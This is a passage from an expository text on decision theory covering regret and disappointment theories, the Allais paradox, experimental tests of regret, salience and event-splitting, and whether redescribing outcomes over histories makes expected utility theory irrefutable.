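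All three options pay 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each. Any theory that values an option only by its own payoffs and their probabilities must rank them equally, and so does regret theory if Q is linear. A convex Q that counts a gap of 2 as eight times as large as a gap of 1 breaks the tie, because the person would then rather fall short by 1 twice than by 2 once. Each option falls short of one rival by 1 twice and of the other by 2 once.

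If the outcomes are payoffs, this violates transitivity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Fishburn's theory also allows cycles, but only among options that differ in their probabilities, so it treats these three as equally good. In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) set out the axioms that the rule requires an agent's preferences to satisfy. For choices between two options, they resemble the axioms from which Savage derived expected utility, but he dropped transitivity and strengthened some of the others.

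### More than two options

The 1982 theories of Bell and of Loomes and Sugden cover only choices between two options. If someone can choose among A, B and C, the pairwise rule gives no answer, because each option loses to another.

The economist John Quiggin proposed an extension in 1994, adding the assumption that an option should be irrelevant if another option on the menu is better in every case. Someone who feels regret then compares her payoff only with the best payoff she could have had from the menu. Gollier writes her utility as U(x, y), where x is her payoff and y is the best payoff available in that case. In the menu of A, B and C, the best payoff is 2 in all three cases. Each option gives her 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the three are tied.

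If only A and B are available, the best payoffs are 1, 2 and 2. A falls short by 1, 1 and 0, while B falls short by 0, 0 and 2. If the pain of regret is the square of the shortfall, A's total is 2 and B's is 4, so she chooses A. Adding C to the menu makes her indifferent between A and B, although their payoffs have not changed.

An extra option can also leave her worse off even if she rejects it, because it might turn out to have been the best. Todd Sarver defined regret aversion this way in 2008. Someone who is regret averse in this sense might prefer never to hear about a bet she would refuse.

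Gollier defines a different attitude, aversion to the risk of regret, by comparing two menus whose payoffs depend on the same fair coin toss. In both menus, a person takes an option that pays 0 on heads and 1 on tails. In the first menu, the best alternative payoff is 1 on heads and 2 on tails, so she always misses out on 1. In the second, it is 2 on heads and 1 on tails, so she misses out on 2 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Her own payoff has the same distribution in both menus, and so does the best alternative payoff. A person who dislikes uncertainty about how much she will regret prefers the first menu.

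Menus also matter to the charge that someone with circular preferences could lose all her money. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extended their theory to larger menus and showed that a person with circular pairwise preferences then does not get stuck in an endless cycle and cannot be bankrupted by a money pump. Quiggin's rule helps explain why. Her preference for A over B applies when A and B are the only options. If she knows that she can have any of the three, she is choosing from a different menu, on which she is indifferent and has no reason to pay for a swap. She may still pay for a useless trade, depending on what she believes about the trades still to come.

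Sugden gave this approach axioms as well, by letting the preference between two options depend on which other options are available. The drawback is that we can no longer infer from a preference for A over B what the person will do when C is also available.

### Theories of disappointment

Bell in 1985 and Loomes and Sugden in 1986 proposed theories based on disappointment instead of regret. Each option's benchmark is its own expected choiceless utility. A result below the benchmark is disappointing, and one above it is elating.

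In a simple version, disappointment and elation are proportional to the distance from the benchmark, and k is the amount by which disappointment outweighs elation. An option's value is its expected choiceless utility minus k times its expected shortfall. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1.05, 1A is worth 1 because it can't disappoint. The benchmark for 1B is about 1.019, and a loser falls short by that full amount, so 1B is worth less than 1 if k is above about 0.64. In the second pair, 2A is worth 0.34 − 0.2244k and 2B is worth 0.3465 − 0.2322k, so 2B is better if k is below about 0.84. Someone with a k of 0.7 therefore makes the usual Allais choices, 1A and 2B. She avoids 1B because losing would fall far short of her high expectations, which neither option in the second pair would give her.

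The economist Faruk Gul used a different benchmark in 1991. In his theory a result disappoints if it is worse than the sure payoff that the person finds exactly as good as the whole lottery. She gives every disappointing result the weight 1 + β instead of 1. If v is the value of the lottery, then

v = [Σ pᵢcᵢ over better results + (1 + β) · Σ pᵢcᵢ over worse results] / [P(better) + (1 + β) · P(worse)]

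"Better" and "worse" here mean better and worse than v. For 1B this gives v = 34.65/(34 + β), which is below 1 when β is above 0.65, the same threshold as for r. 2A is worth 0.34/(1 + 0.66β) and 2B 0.3465/(1 + 0.67β), so 2B is better for every positive β. Gul's theory therefore gives the usual Allais choices over a much wider range than the simple version with k.

The equation is awkward because v appears on both sides. One must know a lottery's value to know which of its results are disappointing. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, found a formula that avoids this circularity and uses only the components of Gul's equation. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, gave the theory new axioms in Savage's framework and connected it to a statistical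 method that penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. The theory had seen little practical use by 2007. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007), in *Eliciting Gul's Theory of Disappointment Aversion by the Tradeoff Method*, suggest that this may be partly because there was no way to measure it, and they adapt the ladder of equal steps, which also measures regret, to the theory.

All these theories value each option separately, so preferences can't go in a circle, and A, B and C are always tied. In these theories, it also makes no difference whether 2A and 2B share a draw, so a person who chooses 2B with separate draws also chooses it with a single visible one. A shared draw can therefore distinguish between the two explanations of the Allais choices. If people stop making the usual choices when they see one draw decide both options, they are probably avoiding regret, but if they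 continue, disappointment is the better explanation.

### Regret over several decisions

The theories so far involve one decision and one moment when the person learns the outcome. Real decisions often depend on earlier ones, which makes it harder to say how a rejected option would have turned out. Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, describe a student who chooses between economics and philosophy and later chooses a career. If he studies economics, he can regret it only by comparison with the life he would have had as a philosophy graduate, and how good that life would have been depends on the career he would have chosen.

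Krähmer and Stone require the economist to recognise that, if he had been a philosophy graduate, he would have been making similar guesses about himself as an economist, so he can't imagine whatever is most comforting. They treat the two possible selves as players in a game. In a "regret equilibrium", each self makes the best choice given what it believes about the other, and both beliefs are correct.

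A person's view of himself can therefore affect how hard he works. In another of their examples, a man became a lawyer instead of a consultant. Failure as a lawyer hurts more if he believes he would have worked hard as a consultant, because he compares it with a successful consulting career. If he believes he would have been lazy, he has less to regret and less reason to make an effort.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hard work raises the payoff in either career from 1 to 2, but the effort has a disutility of 2. Doing worse than the other self by 1 subtracts 1.5 in regret, and doing better by 1 adds 0.5 in rejoicing. If he thinks the consultant would have worked hard, working hard himself adds 1 in payoff and avoids 1.5 in regret, and the total of 2.5 outweighs the effort. If he thinks the consultant would have been lazy, working hard adds 1 in payoff and 0.5 in rejoicing, and the total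 of 1.5 does not. There are two equilibria, one in which both selves work hard and one in which both are lazy, and his preferences don't determine which he will be in.

A later decision can also change how much someone regrets an earlier one. Krähmer and Stone describe an investor who has put money into a risky project instead of a safe one and then receives bad news. If he abandons the project, he loses the investment and will certainly regret not choosing the safe option. If he continues, the project might still succeed, and he would be glad he chose it. In standard theory, only future payoffs should affect whether he continues. An investor who wants to avoid regret has an additional reason to continue, because doing so might spare him regret about his first choice.

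What he will find out matters too. The 1982 theories assume that the chooser learns what both options paid, although Bell allowed for unresolved options in 1983. Krähmer and Stone write the utility of a payoff x as

φ(x) + θ·ρ(φ(x) − r)

Here φ is the utility of the payoff, ρ measures regret or rejoicing, and θ sets how much these feelings matter. The benchmark r is the agent's best estimate of what the best rejected option would have paid, given everything he knows at the end. If he never learns that option's result, r is its expected value. The function ρ is assumed to be concave, so he dislikes uncertainty about the gap between his payoff and the benchmark.

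He therefore prefers not to learn how the options he rejected turned out, and may take more risk to avoid finding out. Suppose option a pays 0 or 200 on a coin toss, and option b pays 90 or 110 on a separate toss. He will see a's result whatever he chooses, but b's only if he chooses b. If he takes a, his benchmark is fixed at 100, and he ends up 100 above or below it. If he takes b, his benchmark is 0 or 200, and he ends up 90 or 110 above or below it. The gap averages 100 either way, but its size is less certain with b. So if he values money in proportion to its amount, he chooses a, although its payoff is far riskier.

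This aversion to information differs from the regret aversion that produces cycles, and it requires only a concave ρ. If ρ is quadratic, the agent avoids information about the option he turned down, but Q is linear, so his choices match expected utility theory whenever he learns the results of both options.

Someone who makes two similar decisions in a row may repeat his first choice, even when the evidence favours switching, to avoid learning how the alternative would have done. But he also has a reason to switch, because his later results would then move with those of the option he first rejected, letting him catch up with the payoff he might have missed. Krähmer and Stone find that the wish to avoid information is stronger when the second decision has small stakes, and that switching becomes more likely as the stakes rise.

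### Risk attitudes that depend on past luck

Past events can also affect choices without any comparison to a rejected option. Dillenberger and Rozen (2015), in *History-dependent risk attitude*, model a person who faces a lottery that resolves in stages. After each stage, she classifies the news as disappointing or elating, depending on whether what remains of the lottery is worse or better than a threshold. Her willingness to take risks at the next stage depends on the whole sequence of disappointing and elating news so far.

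The model is provably equivalent to two patterns of behaviour. First, experience reinforces risk attitudes, so a person is more risk averse after disappointment than after elation. Second, early results affect risk attitudes the most. Suppose two people now hold the same remaining lottery, but one had good news and then bad, while the other had bad news and then good. The first should be more willing to take risks.

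An earlier version of *History-Dependent Risk Attitude* adds that the threshold falls after a disappointment and rises after an elation. After a run of good news, a result that would once have pleased the agent can therefore disappoint her and make her more cautious.

### Is this utility over histories?

The utility function in regret theory has two arguments, the payoff and the forgone payoff, so it is not a utility over money or over any world state described by money alone. Once outcomes include both arguments, an agent that follows the theory maximises expected utility, and even the cycle among A, B and C disappears. If R(d) = d³/2, then Q(d) = d + d³, which gives the same scores as before because the gaps in each pair add up to zero. The expected utility of A is then 2 when B is the alternative and 0 when C is, because A gives a different lottery in each case. In the first, for example,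 the agent gets 0 when it could have had 1, and in the second it gets 0 when it could have had 2. In all three pairs, the preferred option gives the first lottery and the rejected option gives the second, so the three preferences are all the same preference for the first lottery over the second and can't conflict.

But the forgone payoff is a fact about what would have happened, and the history may not include it if nobody ran the rejected lottery. The theory must then either add the forgone payoff to the outcome or use an estimate of it. The first approach resembles the case of Koch and colleagues' doctor, whose utility depended on the patient's results under both treatments. Krähmer and Stone use an estimate, which depends on what the agent believes and has found out. A history can include what the estimate depends on, as long as it records beliefs as well as events.

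Even a record of how every draw would have come out doesn't determine the economics graduate's regret, because his forgone payoff also depends on what he would have decided as a philosopher, at a point he never reached. Dillenberger and Rozen's model fits the definition of a history more closely, because the person did receive the good and bad news that shapes their attitude to risk. To account for disappointment, a history must record how likely the better prize was as well as the result. Regret requires the most information, since it depends on a choice the agent didn't make and on what would have followed from it.

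## Do people feel and choose as the argument says?

Regret explains the Allais choices only if people feel worse about a loss they could have avoided, expect to feel that way, and choose differently because of it. The recall study that Zeelenberg and colleagues reviewed provides some evidence for the feeling, since regret went with a sense that one should have known better. But someone can regret a decision without having considered that regret when she made it, so testing whether regret influences choices requires studying the choices themselves.

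### How people judge a choice after the result

When judging someone else's decision, many people compare the result with what the rejected option would have paid. *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (Loewenfeld, 2024) describes an experiment at the Toulouse School of Economics in which one participant, the agent, chose between two lotteries for another, the principal. The principal received the winnings, saw the choice and the result, and then decided whether to pay the agent a fixed bonus.

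The lotteries resembled options A and B in the example of circular preferences, where A pays 0, 1 or 2 in three equally likely cases and B pays 1, 2 or 0. Adding 0.1 to each of A's payoffs makes A better by any standard that considers only payoffs and their probabilities, but B still pays more in two cases out of three. Principals very often took the better lottery when choosing for themselves, but when judging agents they tended to pay the bonus if the agent's lottery had turned out to pay more than the other. As a result, many principals were more likely to reward an agent for choosing the worse lottery.

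Loewenfeld estimates that most principals judged either entirely by the result or entirely by the choice. Those who judged by the result tended to do worse on measures of cognitive reflection. Most agents expected principals to judge by results, but most of them chose the better lottery anyway.

This gives some support to the commenter who would take a sure $24,000 to avoid explaining a loss, since others might well blame him. However, the principals did not choose for themselves the way they judged others. A comparison that matters to people after the draw may have little effect on their choice before it.

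### Measuring regret from choices

Much of the early evidence against expected utility came from experiments that economists had designed around that theory and that did not directly test its rivals. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, reported an experiment designed to detect both emotions and compare their importance. Several experiments from this period changed which payoffs of two lotteries occurred together, without changing the probabilities within either lottery. Choices shifted as regret theory predicts, but later work found a flaw in the method.

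Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue instead measured Q, the function that gives the net advantage of having chosen the better-paying option. They recruited 82 students at Erasmus University Rotterdam, paid each €10, and let one in ten play out one choice for real money. They excluded 26 students from the analysis. Sixteen of these were so averse to risk that even an extra €820 would not persuade them to take the riskier option, and ten chose options that were plainly worse. They classified 30 of the remaining 56 students as having a convex Q, 12 as having a concave one, and 14 as having a mixed one. The convex group was a small majority of the students analysed but a minority of all who took part.

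Even this result depends on the size of the gap between payoffs. The median results were:

| Gap in choiceless utility | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Q | 1.00 | 1.53 | 2.25 | 3.18 | 4.33 |

A two-step gap counts for less than two one-step gaps, which is the opposite of regret aversion. Only 15 of the 56 students gave a two-step gap more than twice the weight of a one-step gap. Regret aversion does hold for the largest gap, whose weight of 4.33 is more than the combined weight of a four-step gap and a one-step gap, 4.18.

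The measurements were also not fully consistent. Bleichrodt and colleagues measured the value of a double gap a second time with different payoffs, and regret theory predicts that the two values will be equal. The median answers imply about 1.5 by the first method and 2.8 by the second, so the same students appear to have a concave Q for small gaps in one set of questions and a convex Q in the other.

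Loewenfeld points out another problem. Because earlier answers set the sums in later questions, a participant who exaggerates early will see more attractive gambles later. This could make people look regret averse when they are not. Bleichrodt and colleagues tried to prevent such exaggeration by asking for choices instead of stated values and by mixing in unrelated questions. Andersson and colleagues failed to replicate the result in 2023 with workers recruited online, who may have been less likely than students to notice the incentive to exaggerate.

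Even if most people have a convex Q, it may not predict their other choices. Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, tested the prediction that regret-averse people take risks when the chance of a gain is low and avoid them when it is high. The theory also implies that learning the forgone payoff would strengthen both tendencies. They found that regret aversion was common, but participants did not show the risk attitudes the theory predicts.

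### The search for circular preferences

Circular preferences would be strong evidence for regret, because most other theories rule them out. In an example from Loomes and colleagues (1991), option A pays 8 with probability 0.6, B pays 18 with probability 0.3, and C pays 4 for certain. A single draw decides the results, and B wins only when A does. For a regret-averse person, the scores of A against B, B against C and C against A add up to more than zero. She may therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but she can't prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Under expected utility theory the three scores add up to zero, so neither cycle is possible.

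Loomes and colleagues found circular choices in the predicted direction in 1989 and 1991. But people sometimes choose differently when they face the same question twice, which can produce circular choices by accident. Later researchers argued that this inconsistency probably explained the early results.

In a more demanding test published in 2015, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo first measured each participant's utility and Q, then constructed three options that should have produced a circle for that person. According to Loewenfeld, their simulations indicated that the experiment would almost certainly detect the circles if the measurements were right. The circles did not appear. Either the measured Q was wrong or it did not guide the later choices, and both possibilities weaken the case for regret.

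### One draw or two

The most direct test of the argument is to offer the same Allais gambles both with a separate draw for each gamble and with one draw shared between them. The shared draw should remove the reversal if regret causes it, but not if disappointment does. Prospect theory, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, also predicts the same choices either way.

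Another theory makes the same prediction as regret theory without referring to feelings. In *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2011), a person pays most attention to the cases where the two payoffs differ most strikingly, and gives those cases extra weight. The theory ranks the cases from most to least striking, multiplies each case's probability by δ (a number no greater than 1) once for each place down the ranking, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If δ is 1, each case's weight is its true probability.

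The gambles that Kahneman and Tversky used show how this works. In the first pair, one option pays 2,400 for certain. The other pays 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing with probability 0.01. In the second pair, the person chooses between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. Suppose she values money in proportion to its amount. The most striking case in the first pair is the 1% chance of getting nothing instead of 2,400. She therefore takes the certain 2,400 if

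0.01 × 2,400 > δ × 0.33 × 100

which is true when δ is below about 0.73. With a shared draw, the second pair contains the same two cases in which the payoffs differ. The condition is the same, so she makes the same choice and there is no reversal.

With separate draws, the most striking case is the one where the riskier option pays 2,500 and the safer one pays nothing. The riskier option then wins if

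0.2178 × 2,500 − δ × 0.2278 × 2,400 + δ² × 0.1122 × 100 > 0

and this holds for every δ up to 1. A person whose δ is below 0.73 therefore makes the usual Allais choices with separate draws and stops making them with a shared one, just as a regret-averse person does.

In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) tested this in a laboratory with 283 participants (the number comes from an earlier abstract of the paper). Each participant saw three versions of the Allais problem, once with separate draws and once with linked payoffs. Reversals were more than twice as common with separate draws, but they still occurred when the payoffs were linked.

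Bruhin and colleagues then sorted the participants by the theory that best fitted their choices, assigning 38% to prospect theory, 34% to salience theory and 28% to expected utility. Participants in the salience group made about 1.5 times as many preference reversals, in which a person chooses one lottery over another but values the other more highly when she considers each separately. If these results were free of other influences, about a third of people would be choosing roughly as the argument from regret requires.

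### The number of columns

Experimenters usually present the gambles in a table with a column for each case, and separate draws need more columns than a shared draw. For Yudkowsky's 2A and 2B, a shared draw needs three columns, and separate draws add a fourth for the case in which only 2B wins. 2B's $27,000 prize then appears in two columns instead of one, and so does 2A's loss. Someone who gives more weight to a payoff because she sees it more often will therefore move towards 2B without thinking about regret.

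Starmer and Sugden showed in 1993 that people give an event more weight when it is divided into parts, even though its total probability is unchanged. They called this an event-splitting effect, and it could account for much of the earlier evidence for regret theory. When they kept the division of events in the table the same, changing how the payoffs lined up had a much weaker effect that was no longer statistically significant. They still saw some tendency in the direction regret theory predicts and thought it might be clearer in other problems.

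Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, applied the same precaution to the Allais choices. In March 2021 they tested 296 undergraduates at Renmin University of China in Beijing. As in the earlier salience experiments, 149 of them saw the second pair in three columns when the options shared a draw and in four when each had its own. The other 147 saw five columns under both arrangements, with the same probabilities displayed for each payoff.

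In all three sets of gambles, students who saw tables with a varying number of columns made the usual Allais choices much more often when the draws were separate. Results were mixed for students who saw five columns throughout. The percentages below are for this five-column group. Each is the share of students who made the usual Allais choices minus the share who reversed in the opposite direction. The last column gives the estimated additional effect of letting the number of columns vary.

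| Options in the second pair | Shared draw | Separate draws | Extra effect of varying the columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 with probability 33%, or 120 with 34%; otherwise 0 | 16% | 27% | +35 points |
| 95 with probability 25%, or 76 with 30%; otherwise 5 | 11% | 9.5% | +26 points |
| 145 with probability 30%, or 104 with 40%; otherwise 22 | 16% | 3% | +42 points |

Regret theory and salience theory both predict an increase in every row. The first row, which is the closest to Yudkowsky's gambles, shows an increase, but it only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049). The third row shows a decrease, and the evidence for it is stronger (p = 0.012). Averaged over all three rows, the effect of separate draws was about −1 percentage point, and the true effect could easily be zero. The effect of splitting was 34 points.

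Some students made the usual Allais choices even with a shared draw and a constant table. Regret over missing what the other option paid can't explain these reversals, but disappointment or the feeling of having turned down a certainty can, because the safer option in the first pair was certain in all three sets.

Splitting outcomes into parts can also remove the Allais reversal, as it did in Weber's experiment in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*. This complicates a 2012 result from Incekara-Hafalir and Stecher, who compared the usual description of the gambles with Savage's table of numbered tickets. Reversals fell from 60% with the usual description to 40% with the table. The table makes it clear that one ticket decides both options, which should discourage a regret-averse person from reversing. But it also splits the sure prize across three columns, so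 the drop is not clear evidence of regret.

Loewenfeld and Zheng ran a similar check on another experiment that had supported salience theory. It used pairs of lotteries with the same average and variance. In one pair, the first lottery paid 135 with probability 64% and otherwise 60, while the second paid 81 with probability 64% and otherwise 156. The second lottery has the larger but less likely top prize. With the number of columns held constant, students chose lotteries of the second kind 53% of the time when high payoffs tended to occur together and 51% when they did not, which was not a significant difference. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, who ran the original experiment, also did not find the predicted effect when they repeated this test with the columns controlled.

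### Two options with the same chances

A constant table removes the splitting problem, but the absence of an effect in one set of gambles doesn't show that people feel no regret. A person may prefer the riskier option so strongly that regret can't change her mind. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, avoided this by giving both options exactly the same payoffs and probabilities. One of their tasks had three equally likely cases:

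| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 101 | 53 | 0 |
| Second option | 0 | 101 | 53 |

These two options come from a circle like that of A, B and C. The first option's payoff is 101 higher than the second's in one case, and 48 and 53 lower in the other two. A regret-averse person must choose the first, because she gives extra weight to the largest gap. Salience theory makes the same prediction. Someone who considers only each option's own payoffs has no preference and should choose each about half the time.

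Loewenfeld reports one laboratory and two online experiments with just over 900 people in total. In the standard version of the task, participants chose the option that regret aversion favours in 48.1% of cases in the laboratory, 45.1% in the first online experiment and 39.0% in the second. The laboratory result is close to chance. The online results are clearly below 50%, so participants there leaned towards the option that usually gives a slightly better outcome.

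This preference was strong enough to cost some of them money. In the second online experiment, Loewenfeld and Zheng raised every payoff of one option by about 2%, 6% or 18% of a lottery's average payoff, which made that option plainly better. In the standard version, participants chose the worse option 15.2% of the time when the better one was the option that is usually ahead, and 27.1% of the time when the better one was the option that regret aversion favours.

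Averages could hide a group of regret-averse people, so Loewenfeld and Zheng also looked for groups of participants who chose alike. They found no group that chose as regret theory predicts. About 49% of participants were not sensitive to how the payoffs lined up and almost always took the better option when there was one. About 17% consistently preferred the option that usually paid more, even when it was worse overall, and another 21% leaned weakly the same way. The remaining 13% chose more or less at random.

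The Rotterdam measurements of Q are closer to this result than they first appear. The median value for a double gap is 1.53, so being ahead by one step in two cases is worth more than being ahead by two steps in one. The curve's shape for small gaps therefore predicts the online choices, although its shape for large gaps suggests the opposite.

The 17% may well care about forgone payoffs, but they seem to mind how often they fall short more than how far. If this is regret, Q is concave for them, and regret will not produce the usual Allais choices in the way the 1982 theories proposed. A simpler possible explanation is that they choose whichever option is more likely to pay more than the other, a rule called probability dominance that does not require emotion. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Correlation sensitivity*, registered a laboratory experiment with students to compare the two explanations,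 and ran it in October 2024.

### Telling regret from attention

Regret is hard to distinguish from salience in choices between two options, because the theories are mathematically similar. Herweg and Müller showed in 2021 that, for such choices, the original regret theory is a special case of salience theory, which is a special case of a more general regret theory. But the theories differ in why people compare payoffs. A regretful person cares about which payoffs occur together because that determines what she missed, whereas a person drawn to striking contrasts may respond to payoffs that merely appear next to each other on the screen.

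In their second online experiment, Loewenfeld and Zheng used a wheel of fortune with coloured fields to separate the payoffs the options gave on each colour from the payoffs shown side by side in a table. In one version, both options paid the same amount on every colour, so participants had nothing to regret, but the table put unequal payoffs next to each other. Participants chose the option that regret and salience would normally favour only 46.1% of the time, significantly less than half.

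In another version, the table put equal payoffs next to each other, but the options paid different amounts on each colour, so a participant had to match the colours to find out what she might miss. The figure was 43.3%, compared with 39.0% in the standard version, where the payoffs next to each other also occurred together. Both kinds of comparison therefore seem to influence choices. The deliberate kind may matter slightly more, but the difference between 46.1% and 43.3% could be due to chance. In all three versions, the effect was the opposite of what regret and salience theory predict.

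Feedback offers another way to separate the theories, because people should fear regret more when they are about to find out what they missed. In the laboratory, participants chose the option that regret aversion favours 47.8% of the time when they learned their result at once, and 48.4% when they did not. In the first online experiment, the figures were 44.8% and 45.4%. Immediate feedback made little difference on average, with a combined 95% confidence interval from a decrease of 3.7 percentage points to an increase of 2.4. This evidence against regret is weakened because participants always learned at the end the result of the choice that determined their payment, so they could expect some regret in either condition.

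An option that people can see but can't choose provides a sharper test of whether regret or attention explains their choices. People can't regret passing up an option they could not have taken, but it can still draw their attention to a payoff. Frydman and Mormann added such a decoy to the Allais gambles in 2018 and found that it changed how participants valued the other lotteries. This result fits an explanation based on attention better than one based on regret. Bruhin and colleagues cite it as evidence that the value of a lottery depends on the context in which it appears.

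If regret caused the Allais choices, we might also expect real prizes to make them more common. With imaginary prizes, nobody loses anything by taking 1B, so people who want to avoid regret have less to fear. *Allais from Experience* (Harman and Gonzalez, 2015) reports that in two earlier studies, real payments made reversals less common but did not eliminate them. Participants may think harder when money is at stake, but if so, some of the reversals come from carelessness and not from a wish to avoid regret.

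### Choosing again after a win or a loss

In Dillenberger and Rozen's model, past luck changes a person's willingness to take later risks. Evidence that people respond to past results isn't enough to show this, because a loss gives information to someone who doesn't know the odds, and an agent that cares only about final states should respond to that information too. The past matters in its own right only if it changes a person's choices when she learns nothing new about the options from it.

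Harman and Gonzalez studied Allais choices in which people had to learn the odds. They recruited 100 people online and used two pairs of options. The first pair offered 1,000 points for certain or a gamble that gave 5,000 with probability 0.10, 1,000 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. The second pair offered an 11% chance of 1,000 or a 10% chance of 5,000. When participants read the probabilities and chose between imaginary sums, 58% took the sure 1,000 in the first pair, but only 11% took the smaller prize in the second.

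In another part of the experiment, the same people saw two blank buttons and clicked 100 times for each pair of gambles. Each click showed only the result of the button they pressed, and their points earned them real money. The overall Allais pattern disappeared. Individual participants still reversed their preferences about as often as when they read the probabilities, so reversals in one direction must have largely cancelled out those in the other.

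Harman and Gonzalez found that people who reversed explored less and responded differently to rare results. A surprising result could make them switch to the other button, and their choice depended partly on how recently the surprise had happened. Harman and Gonzalez compare this to the hot-stove effect, in which one bad experience makes someone avoid an option and so keeps her from learning that it is usually good. Past results affect choice here, but this does not require utility over histories. A person who wants only points has a reason to avoid a button that seems bad, even if she judged it from too few clicks.

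In 2003, Barron and Erev found consistent choices when participants chose between blank buttons. One pair of buttons gave 3,000 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, and the other gave a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. Participants preferred the button with the larger prize in both pairs, whereas people who read descriptions of such gambles usually choose the certain 3,000 in the first pair and the chance of 4,000 in the second. Participants could learn about a button only by pressing it, so they didn't know they were turning down a certainty, and they never saw what the other button would have given. Both versions of the regret penalty would therefore have been weak. That may explain the result, but so may people's tendency to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience.

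In a 2006 experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker, participants made 15 choices of the Allais kind from tables that stated the probabilities, which removed uncertainty about the odds. Participants in one group rolled a twenty-sided die after each choice to see what they would have won, while the other group saw no results until the end. Violations of expected utility became less common over the experiment in the group that rolled the die, but persisted in the group without feedback.

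These participants learned nothing new about the odds from the rolls, so something else about seeing the results must have changed their choices. It may have helped them understand what a small probability means, or shown them that losing was less unpleasant than they expected. Either explanation is a problem for the view that the Allais choices express a considered wish to avoid regret, because the pattern weakened as people experienced the results they were supposed to fear.

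## If the path may count, does the theory still rule anything out?

People who make the Allais choices even when one visible draw settles both gambles can't be doing so to avoid regret over a missed payoff. A defender of expected utility could say that they dislike having refused a certainty. If another experiment ruled that out, the defender could always try another description, because outcomes can include anything the agent cares about. The economist Paul Samuelson wrote in 1952 that if he met every failed axiom by moving to a space with more dimensions, one could "legitimately regard my theories as irrefutable and meaningless". Faria (2016) quotes the remark in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, a thesis that criticises the practice.

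### A utility function for any behaviour

Take any agent, however erratic, and write down what it would do at every point where it might have to choose, given everything that had happened before. Call this rule π. Then define a utility function over complete histories:

u(h) = 1 if the agent follows π at every choice in h, and u(h) = 0 otherwise

If the agent follows π, every history that can result has utility 1, so the agent's expected utility is 1, the highest possible. Any departure from π that has positive probability lowers expected utility below 1. The agent is therefore maximising expected utility, even if following π means accepting a bet on Mondays, refusing the same bet on Tuesdays and destroying its own money on Wednesdays. Critics of some forecasts about advanced AI use the same construction.

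A utility function over final sums of money can't explain, for example, why someone would pay $1 to get back to where she started.

Circular preferences are just as easy to accommodate. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, we can replace the three outcomes with six by recording what the agent turned down. We then give utility 1 to "A instead of B", "B instead of C" and "C instead of A", and 0 to the other three. Transitivity no longer applies, because it only connects preferences that share an outcome and these three no longer share any. The cycle in regret theory disappeared in a similar way, but there the payoffs and the regret function fixed the utilities in advance, whereas here we set the utilities to match the agent's choices.

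This result is compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The axioms constrain an agent's preferences over all possible lotteries, but the agent's behaviour reveals very few of those preferences, and the function u fills in the rest consistently.

There is at least one desire the theory can't represent. In an exercise from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent wants above all not to maximise expected utility. It also has a weaker desire to be free from pain, and it is deciding whether to bang its head against the wall. Suppose satisfying the first desire is worth 2 and satisfying the second is worth 1. If sitting still has the higher expected utility, it is worth 1, while banging is worth 2 because it fails to maximise. If banging has the higher expected utility, it is worth 0 and sitting still is worth 3. If the two have equal expected utility, both maximise, so banging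 is worth 0 and sitting still is worth 1. Each assumption leads to a contradiction, so no utility function can represent this desire. But a utility function can still represent an agent that bangs its head, so the exception doesn't rule out any behaviour.

### Committing to a description in advance

Schwarz accepts in the textbook that the theory by itself rules out no behaviour, but he doesn't think this is necessarily a problem, because scientists can usually test a hypothesis only together with background assumptions. For example, we can safely assume that players at the world chess tournament want to win and know where the pieces are. Given those assumptions, a player who gives away a queen for nothing has probably failed to maximise expected utility.

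Experiments test regret theory in the same way. Once regret theorists specify which payoffs people compare and how much the differences matter, their theory predicts how people will choose between gambles that depend on the same draw. Many of those predictions failed. A description of outcomes can be refuted if its supporters commit to it before they see the choices. Nobody can commit to u beforehand, because writing it down requires already knowing what the agent will do.

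The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related limit, which is to choose the description that best balances simplicity against fit with all the agent's preferences. The function u fits perfectly but is as complicated as the behaviour itself. The encyclopedia also describes a different response, which is to accept that every agent fits the theory and use it to organise an agent's beliefs and desires, rather than as a standard that an agent could fail to meet.

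In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) think that anyone who redescribes outcomes needs more than a plausible story about what the agent cares about. They should also develop the redescription with the tools of decision theory and check that it both preserves the threatened axiom and produces the puzzling choices. When Baccelli and Mongin do this for the Allais choices, using theories of regret and disappointment, they find that redescription can do either but not both.

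The model with the fixed penalty r shows why this is difficult. It produces the usual choices only if someone who loses 2B never learns whether 2A would have won. But then losing 1B brings regret and losing 2B doesn't, so 2B is no longer a 34% chance of playing 1B. The usual choices are consistent with the axiom only because it doesn't apply to this pair of choices.

Schwarz would still prefer to keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and put limits on the utility function. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) discusses a 2017 book by the philosopher Richard Bradley that largely endorses redefining outcomes. Schwarz reports that Mongin and Baccelli consider it "utterly unpractical" to model regret this way, and concedes that they may be right.

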